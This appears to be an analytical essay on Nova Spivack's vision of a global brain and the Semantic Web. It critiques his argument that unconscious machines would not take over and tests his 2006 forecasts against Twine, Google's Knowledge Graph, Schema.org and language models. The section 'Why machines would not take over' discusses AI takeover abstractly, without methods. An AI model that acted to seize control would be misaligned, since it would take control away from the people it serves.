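The members of a crowd are unaware of the whole and have no common purpose, but the crowd can still behave intelligently. A flock of birds, for example, turns together because each bird adjusts to its neighbours. A group, such as a family, an army or a company, has a structure and usually a chain of command. Spivack rated most groups about as intelligent as simple animals. A collective becomes a meta-individual, a new individual made up of its members, once it has a sophisticated model of itself.

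Spivack gave several examples of crowds and groups but none of a meta-individual. A large company comes close to his description, since its accounts, staff surveys and organisation charts together form a detailed model of itself. But he classed companies as groups, and he did not specify how much better a company's model of itself would have to be for it to count as a meta-individual.

Kelly discussed the stages in *The Ninth Transition of Evolution*, a post for The Technium that was out by 6 November, when a blogger reposted it in *Kevin Kelly's Latest* (2008). He read them as a path of increasing structure, but suspected that there were more than three stages, or more than one path. He thought the main difficulty was specifying what was being structured, and guessed that it was information. He compared the stages to eight major transitions that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs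 Szathmáry had identified in the history of life, such as the one from single cells to multicellular organisms. A ninth transition would join people and their machines.

Kelly expected the ninth transition to bring more cooperation, wider interdependence, more complex flows of information and "a new level of control". By including control, he restored Turchin's criterion, which Spivack had replaced with a self-image. A self-image can show beekeepers, farmers and pesticide makers that the hives are dying without making anyone stop spraying.

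Turchin's collaborators doubted that humanity was close to such a transition. Principia Cybernetica's *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain* compares society to slime moulds and sponges, whose cells can live alone or together. By this comparison, people are still far more independent than an animal's cells, although the page describes a continuing trend towards global integration.

Michel Bauwens of the P2P Foundation, which promotes cooperation between equals over networks, responded most warmly. He called the essay "brilliant", sent long excerpts to a mailing list on 1 November and planned two blog posts about it for the following week. The blog Futurismic was less respectful. Its post *Turn on, jack in, zone out* suggested that readers might find Spivack's vision "techno-hippie", and the writer promised to have a cerebral jack fitted.

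### Why machines would not take over

Bauwens devoted one of his two posts to Spivack's argument that machines would not take over. Put together from the essay and the interview with Van Nuys, the argument runs as follows:

1. Consciousness is a fundamental feature of the universe, like space, time and energy.
2. Nobody can make a fundamental feature. A nervous system only channels consciousness, much as a circuit channels electricity.
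3. Software cannot channel consciousness, because a program operates too many levels above the physical world.
4. Machines that run software will therefore stay unconscious, and people will be the ones who know what the system is thinking.
5. Unconscious machines will probably not become intelligent enough to take over.
6. The One Machine will therefore serve people and not replace them.

Chris Watkins, who worked on the sustainability wiki Appropedia, answered Bauwens within hours. He found Spivack's stages of development interesting but considered the claim about consciousness a mystical belief. He asked why, if consciousness is a property of the universe, nobody could capture it artificially. Spivack's comparison with electricity strengthens this objection, since people build circuits. Spivack had partly conceded the point. In 2006 he wrote that a synthetic device might someday channel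 consciousness, though he thought it highly unlikely, and in 2008 he told Van Nuys that artificial intelligence would probably need a system much more like a human body. His premises therefore leave conscious machines possible, though they rule out conscious programs on ordinary computers.

Bauwens replied the next day that the burden of proof was on the people who make the machines. Spivack's prediction that machines would probably never be conscious still needs its own support, though the reply is a fair answer to anyone who believes they already are.

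Spivack tried to illustrate the difference between computers and brains with the example of a cube. He told Van Nuys that nothing in the space around a computer affects a cube floating in one of its programs, because engineers design the circuits to keep disturbances out. When a person imagines a cube, however, the image depends on a brain that Spivack believed to be highly sensitive to events at the quantum level. In this example, the brain differs from the computer in how much outside noise it lets in, but he did not explain why letting in noise should produce awareness.

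Sleep is also a problem for the idea. The neuroscientists Koch and Tononi (2008) pointed out that consciousness fades as deep sleep begins, although the neurons in the relevant system fire about as much as in quiet wakefulness. A sleeping brain is just as close to the physical world as a waking one, so closeness alone cannot make a brain conscious. Koch and Tononi thought that a conscious machine was still a very long way off, but that researchers could start working towards one.

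Even if machines stay unconscious, they could still take over unless high intelligence requires consciousness. In 2006 Spivack mostly denied that it does, writing only that the very highest forms of intelligence "may" require it. By 2008 he was relying on that possibility when he wrote that machines would probably not get smart enough to exterminate humanity because they would not be conscious. Yet in another passage of the same essay, which Futurismic quoted, he allowed that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence "a billionfold" while people remained the most conscious part of the system, and machines that intelligent would be smart enough to take over.

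Showing that intelligence and consciousness go together would not be enough either. In a doctoral thesis in computer science, Bennett (2025) links the two and then explains how to build a conscious machine. If he is right, machines could have both.

The last step, which infers that machines are people's servants from the claim that people are the ones who know, is also weak. When a car's brakes fail, the driver is the only part of the system that knows where the car is going, but this knowledge does not give the driver control.

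### The evidence from physics

Spivack looked to physics for signs that consciousness is fundamental. In the double-slit experiment, particles pass through two narrow openings and build up a striped pattern on a screen, but the stripes disappear if a detector records which opening each particle went through. Spivack took this to show that observation affects matter, and suggested it as a measurable effect of consciousness. The physicist Eugene Wigner once held a similar view but later gave it up. The usual objection is that the detector removes the stripes whether or not anyone reads it, so "observation" means a physical interaction that leaves a record. Even if a conscious observer were necessary, the experiment would not show that only living things can be conscious.

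He also cited microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, where he believed there was evidence of computation at or near the quantum level. In the essay he used them to argue that the brain has many more processors than the inventor Ray Kurzweil had assumed, so computers would take longer to overtake it. This argument affects when computers would catch up and has no bearing on whether they can be conscious.

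In the interview he went further and used quantum effects to tie human thought directly to space and time. This requires the effects to last long enough to influence thinking. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that they would vanish within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas a nerve cell takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Scott Hagan, Stuart Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled the wrong process, and that corrected figures gave 10 to 100 microseconds. That is still too short, though they proposed ways in which a cell might prolong the effects.

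Spivack's evidence for a collective consciousness came from the Global Consciousness Project, which began at Princeton and runs random number generators around the world. Their outputs should be unrelated, but according to Spivack they become correlated around events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. He mentioned the speculation that many minds focused on one thing might alter some kind of field.

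Such a result depends heavily on which hours the researchers examine. Edwin May and James Spottiswoode reanalysed the data for 11 September and found that a slightly shorter or longer period would have made the formal result insignificant. The Project's defenders answer that they fixed their tests in advance for hundreds of events, and that the combined result is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Peter Bancel, who had analysed the Project's data for years, concluded in 2017 that the data did not support the idea of a global consciousness and better fitted an effect connected with the experimenters.

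The Project also conflicts with Spivack's example of the cube. Its generators are electronic devices shielded from electrical interference. If a field of consciousness can reach them, shielding does not cut a machine off from consciousness.

### Whether the whole could be conscious

Spivack held that the superorganism was conscious only through its members. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* that a group could have its own stream of experience. If materialism is true, a person is conscious because of how their matter is organised. Schwitzgebel thinks the United States is organised in a relevantly similar way, since it responds to its surroundings, monitors its own condition, and reports on and criticises itself. He also imagines aliens who talk and act intelligently but have colonies of insects instead of brain cells.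 It would seem arbitrary to deny that they are conscious just because their parts are animals.

Spivack was not a materialist, so he could reject the argument at the start. But he reasoned in much the same way about the self. If a brain with billions of parts can have a sense of self and some form of awareness, he asked Van Nuys, why not the Web? He then placed the Web's awareness in the minds of the people watching it, without explaining why the comparison with the brain should stop there. In later versions of Tononi's theory of consciousness, when one system contains another, only the more tightly integrated of the two is conscious. That offers a reason to stop there, but it also implies that the superorganism is not conscious, whereas Spivack had called it "already conscious".

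This disagreement also affects the argument about a takeover. In 2006 Spivack expected the global mind to have some thoughts too big for any one person to understand or even recognise. Kelly had already drawn the natural conclusion in a 1994 book, writing in a passage reproduced by Elon University that people "will be unconscious of what the global mind ponders". If only people are conscious and no person can grasp these thoughts, then nobody is aware of them. But Spivack's argument requires people to be aware of everything the machine thinks. The mirror could offer them a summary, but that would give even more power to whoever wrote it.

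### A long wait as a safeguard

In 2006 Spivack had given another reason for optimism that does not depend on consciousness. He expected the global mind to take a very long time to emerge, and a civilisation that destroys its environment or falls to one criminal regime after another would not last that long. Only a sustainable civilisation could therefore produce a global mind, and he wrote that such a civilisation "is a non-evil civilization".

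This assurance does not make a good future more likely. It implies only that a civilisation that goes badly wrong will never have a global mind. The assumption that a sustainable civilisation will be good is also doubtful. Ancient Egypt lasted some three thousand years, with interruptions, under kings who claimed to be divine and kept slaves. Even a good civilisation could lose control of the mirror after building it.

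Heylighen was just as optimistic, but for a different reason. In *The Global Superorganism* (2007), he argued that closer integration leads towards more freedom and diversity, not towards a totalitarian system. His claim could be wrong, but it does not depend on the superorganism forming slowly.

Spivack's argument works only if the global mind takes long enough to arrive for bad civilisations to be weeded out, but he soon gave a shorter estimate. In October 2008 he told Van Nuys that the Web would probably start to become more self-aware "in a couple of decades". That might fall well short of a complete global mind, but he had called self-awareness the crucial step. Many dictatorships have lasted longer than twenty years, so that is too little time for the weeding out he describes.

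## What became of the forecasts

In the 2006 essay, Spivack warned that the Semantic Web would "take decades", then gave it a timetable, which ran for twenty years and ended in November 2026. The table compares that timetable and the essay's forecasts about tools and Google with what happened. Structured data here means facts on a page in a form that software can read.

| Forecast of November 2006 | Due | What happened | Result |
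|---|---|---|---|
| Products for ordinary consumers within a year or two | November 2008 | Spivack's company opened its own product, Twine, to the public in October 2008 | Met |
| Commercial tools for developers within a few years | About 2010 | In August 2010 Spivack still complained of the lack of them | Missed |
| At least a few "killer apps" within five years | November 2011 | Twine closed in 2010; Google launched its Knowledge Graph in 2012 | Missed |
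| Use in many of the most popular sites within ten years | November 2016 | Google, Microsoft and Facebook adopted simplified or private versions | Partly met |
| Tools that let experts record knowledge as easily as they speak, within ten years | November 2016 | Nothing of the kind by then; language models later came close | Missed |
| All content and applications on the Internet within twenty years | November 2026 | In October 2024 about half of Web pages contained any structured data | Missed |
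| If Google entered the field, it would probably do so by buying a company | None | Google bought Metaweb in July 2010 | Met |

Spivack at first became more optimistic. In April 2008 he guessed that the Semantic Web would be mainstream around 2010, The Next Web reported from a conference. But by 2010 he was calling it possibly "a missed opportunity".

### Twine

Spivack's own Twine was the only consumer product that arrived on time. He told VentureBeat that it was becoming what he had always dreamed of making. Users joined groups, called twines, that collected articles and bookmarks on a shared interest. Software then identified the people and places in each item, wrote a summary and suggested related links.

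*Case Study* (Wissner and Spivack, 2009) described how Radar Networks built Twine on RDF and OWL. The site kept its data in a few very long tables, with one fact per row. An ordinary database would hold Sue Smith's name, birthday and employer in a single row, which a program can read in one step. Twine's database spread them over several rows, so a program had to match the table against itself to collect them, which was slow with billions of rows. But this design let developers add a new kind of fact while the site was running, without redesigning the database.

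The site's early figures looked good. In December 2008, *The Twine that Binds* (pbokelly, 2008) quoted a *Fast Company* report of 700,000 unique visitors and about 50,000 registered users. According to Wissner and Spivack, by March 2009 the site had nearly a million visitors a month and 100,000 registered contributors, and its software had generated three million tags. They also gave a growth rate of about 80 per cent a month, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure. If 700,000 was a monthly count, growth at that rate would have brought it to about four million by March.

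Radar Networks was gone a year later. It had tried to raise more money and failed, and Spivack told VentureBeat that it then needed "a good home". Evri, a Seattle company that used similar technology to sort news, bought it in early 2010. Evri soon closed Twine.com and moved most of that site's features to its own, according to Xconomy's *Evri Absorbs Twine, Goes Mobile for Tech News on Android Phones*.

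Spivack gave his explanation that August in New Tech Post's *Interview (Part 2): Nova Spivack On The Fragmentation Of The Semantic Web* (2010). He said the recession had arrived just as the company needed funds for a new version, which would have let people build search engines together around their interests and which he thought could have been a killer app. He also blamed the technology. Databases for RDF were still research projects, he said, and a real application cannot take a week to load data that it needs every hour. Yet a case study he had co-written the year before described Radar's own database as "highly scalable". *How Semantic and Social Search Are Evolving* (Huang, 2010) summarised a blog post on the lessons of Twine in which Spivack advised founders to raise less, spend less and become profitable sooner.

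All of this may be true, but it doesn't address whether users wanted the semantics. The most popular twine was called "Cool", and its thousands of members posted the coolest things they found, which requires no ontology. The case study itself credited human editors with most of the site's knowledge of its subjects. Twine's closure is therefore weak evidence against the Semantic Web, and its brief popularity is equally weak evidence in favour, since a plain link-sharing site might have attracted the same users.

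### Google buys a database

Spivack's best forecast was about a competitor, Google. In 2006 he doubted that it would lead the field, because it was too attached to its existing technology, and he expected it to wait and buy the winner. In July 2010 Google bought Metaweb, which owned an open database called Freebase. Associated Press' *Google buys Metaweb to 'improve search'* (2010) reported that the database covered more than 12 million people, companies, films and other things.

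Freebase became one of the sources for the Knowledge Graph, which Google added to its search engine in May 2012. Google's *Introducing the Knowledge Graph* explained it with the query "taj mahal". A search engine that matches keywords treats this as two words, whereas the Knowledge Graph has separate entries for the monument and the musician, so the user can choose between them. At launch it held more than 500 million objects and 3.5 billion facts. Even if it counts as a killer app, it launched six months after the five-year term ended.

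It also left out much of what Spivack had thought essential. John Giannandrea, Metaweb's former chief technology officer, said in Xconomy's *Google Gets A Second Brain, Changing Everything About Search* (2012) that the company "explicitly avoided hard problems about reasoning". Metaweb wanted a collection large enough to be useful, including roller coasters and cocktail recipes, which existing ontologies did not cover. The difficult part was finding duplicates. A record for "Harrison Ford" might belong to any of ten people. Knowing that he is a film actor narrows the choice, and his year of birth distinguishes him from a silent-film actor of the same name. Duplicates become easier to find as the database gains facts, so size helped with a problem that Spivack had expected careful definitions to solve.

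Google chose which facts to add and display by studying what people searched for. The facts it showed about Tom Cruise answered 37 per cent of the questions that users went on to ask about him. This approach is much closer to O'Reilly's view than to Spivack's. O'Reilly thought companies learn most from data that people contribute without meaning to.

People who worked on the Semantic Web saw both benefits and risks in Google's purchase of Metaweb. Hondros (2010), in *Metaweb joins Google*, feared that Google would bypass the open standards in favour of its own. Spivack complained to New Tech Post that Google, Microsoft and Facebook were all ignoring the standards, perhaps deliberately, and compared them to a company whose email works with nobody else's. The comparison fails because email has to reach people on other systems, whereas a search company can answer questions from a private database.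 Spivack had also thought in 2006 that the winner of the Semantic Web race might displace Google, but Google bought the contender, Metaweb.

### How far the tags spread

Public tagging grew as well once search companies gave site owners a reason to do it. In 2011 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing the contents of Web pages, and the Russian search company Yandex soon joined them. Schema.org's coordinator is Dan Brickley, who had defended small vocabularies against Shirky in 2003.

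The research project Web Data Commons has measured the growth of structured data since 2010, when 5.7 per cent of the pages it examined contained some. In October 2024, it found structured data on 51 per cent of 2.4 billion pages and 44 per cent of 37.4 million websites (Brinkmann 2025). The descriptions had also become fuller. The average page using JSON-LD, now the most common format, contained 57 separate statements in that format, up from 10 in 2015. Tagged job advertisements appeared on 63,000 sites, nine times as many as in 2017.

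A looser definition gives a higher figure. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of structured data formats* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of websites used at least one format in April 2026, up from 45 per cent at the start of 2018. The most common was Open Graph, which mainly tells social networks what title and picture to display with a shared link. Spivack had something richer in mind, and about a fifth of websites still used none of these formats.

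Most of the tags also give little information about a page's content. In June 2026 Google and Schema.org began publishing monthly figures for the use of each term, as *Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset* (2026) explains. PPC Land's *Google and Schema.org finally show how the web uses structured data* (2026) reports that only 12 of the vocabulary's 958 types of thing appear on more than ten million domains. Most of those 12 describe the layout of a site, such as its navigation links and search box, and publishing software generates them automatically. Spivack was right that people would not add metadata by hand, but the software that adds it mostly records information it already has about how the site is arranged.

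Much is missing in medicine, the subject of Spivack's 2004 example. Types such as "medical condition" appear on between 10,000 and 100,000 domains, but few sites use the detailed properties that would let a program connect a condition to an organ. Across the whole vocabulary, 77 per cent of terms appear on fewer than 1,000 domains. *About Usage Statistics* points out that specialist terms have few possible users, so some of this low usage is to be expected. It also explains that a domain is counted even if it rarely uses a term, so the figures for popular terms overstate how much of the Web those terms describe.

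Spivack was largely right that ontologies would compete until a few dominated, since Schema.org is now the most popular vocabulary in the main formats. He had expected developers to follow the content, but site owners added the tags that search engines rewarded. Millions of domains tagged their lists of frequently asked questions while Google gave such lists extra space in its results, which it later cut back. Search engines ended the deadlock in which nobody tagged pages because nobody used the tags, but this left a few companies to decide which tags were worth having.

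Wikidata, which the Wikimedia movement started in 2012, is closer to the original plan. Volunteers and their programs have built an open database of more than 100 million items, which anyone can search using the Semantic Web's query language. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation split the query service in two because its database software could not keep up with the growth, the kind of problem Spivack had complained of in 2010.

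### Learning from untagged text

The essay's most attractive promises came true, but through language models rather than the technology Spivack expected. He expected people to search in everyday language, and software to ask them questions in return, suggest replies to their email, file their documents and stand in for an absent expert. Language models now do all of this, though less reliably than he promised. He said that a search would return precisely what the user wanted "and nothing else", but language models sometimes give false answers that sound confident. Nobody has solved spam either, and language models make it cheaper to write.

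Developers train a language model mostly on ordinary text. The model receives part of a passage, such as "the heart pumps blood through the", and estimates which word comes next. The training software then compares the estimate with the author's word and adjusts the model slightly to make that word more likely. Repeated over trillions of words, this process rewards anything that improves the estimates, including grammar, facts about hearts and the fact that young children do not marry. A current model can find the error in Sue Smith's record without a rule about the minimum age for marriage.

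No one has to tag the text used to train a language model to predict the next word, because the next word serves as the label. Spivack had favored metadata over software that could read, but he was right that such software would have to be taught an enormous amount. Current models are trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime. He did not foresee that the training material could be text people had already written for other purposes and put on the Web.

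Much of that text came from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies a large sample of the Web and gives the copies away. OpenAI drew 60 per cent of the training mix for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, from a filtered version of the archive. Common Crawl added 2.16 billion pages in October 2026. Spivack has served on its board, so he helped oversee a main source of material for the approach he had judged too hard. Web Data Commons counts its tags in the same archive. Developers who prepare the pages for training usually keep only the visible text, which removes most of the tags.

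Structured data still has uses that training cannot replace. A model that finished training last spring has no record of today's washing machine prices, but it can look them up on a tagged page. According to PPC Land, structured data has long been one of the clearest signals to Google of what a page contains, and Google's AI search features depend on that understanding. In October 2025 Wikimedia's German branch opened a version of Wikidata that language models can search by meaning. In these cases the model reads the text and the database supplies facts that people can check. This is close to the compromise between smarter data and smarter software that Spivack described in 2008, although it now relies more on the software than on the data.

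### Central nodes and clever machines

Spivack doubted in 2006 that the global brain would have a central node, because no single system could keep up with changes happening everywhere at once. This has held up well as engineering, since Google's index and the large language models run on many thousands of machines and no one computer contains the Web. Control is more concentrated, because in late 2026 a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run the most capable models in their data centres for people all over the world. Spivack had allowed for "certain large services" within a distributed whole, which could include these firms, but he had also relied on open standards and wide distribution to keep power from the few. Models that anyone can download and run offer some of that protection, although they are not the most capable ones.

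His 2008 view of machine intelligence has fared worse. He thought machines would not become very smart for a long time, if ever, partly because they would not be conscious. Eighteen years later, AI systems complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They still fail at some things that people find easy. Spivack never defined "very smart", but it is hard to think of a 2008 definition that would have excluded machines with these abilities.

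Researchers have not settled whether any of these systems is conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive, which would rule out conscious programs on ordinary computers. Spivack had ruled them out too. The same year Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed checking AI systems for features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness, which assumes that the right program might be enough. If today's systems are conscious, Spivack was wrong that software could not be. If they are not, then a great deal of intelligence does not need consciousness, and his reason for expecting machines to stay limited was wrong.

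### Claims that could fail

The idea of a global brain is much harder to refute than the forecasts because it fits every outcome, which also means it gives no reason to expect one outcome over another. If the Semantic Web had covered the Internet by 2026, supporters would have said that the brain was forming. Language models spread instead, and supporters can say the same of them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, offered a version of the idea in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), in which larger minds arise when smaller ones cooperate, and people and AI are taking the next such step. If a few firms come to dominate, supporters can compare them to regions of the cortex.

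Some of Spivack's wording made his forecasts harder to test. He wrote that the global mind would be smart "by definition" and that, if it ever emerged, the civilisation around it would also be sustainable by definition. In 2008 he called the superorganism "already conscious", but he counted conscious people as part of it, so no discovery about computers could have proved him wrong. He estimated that artificial processors would overtake human nervous systems within 100 to 200 years, but gave no way of comparing the two.

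The timetable, by contrast, could be checked, because it named a technology and set short time limits. The forecast about Google had no date, but it would have failed if Google had built its own database from scratch. The forecast about metadata was also specific, since it compared the cost of two methods that people later tried.

One dated forecast, Spivack's 2008 prediction that the Web would start becoming more self-aware within a couple of decades, remains open until around 2028. In 2010 he co-founded Bottlenose, whose software tracked trends on social media and later on television and radio. This was much like the mirror he had wanted to hold up to the Web, but he had imagined a mirror for everyone, and Bottlenose's customers were companies watching their markets. Whether such a service would count as the start of self-awareness depends on how detailed and how widely used the mirror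 has to be, which Spivack did not specify.
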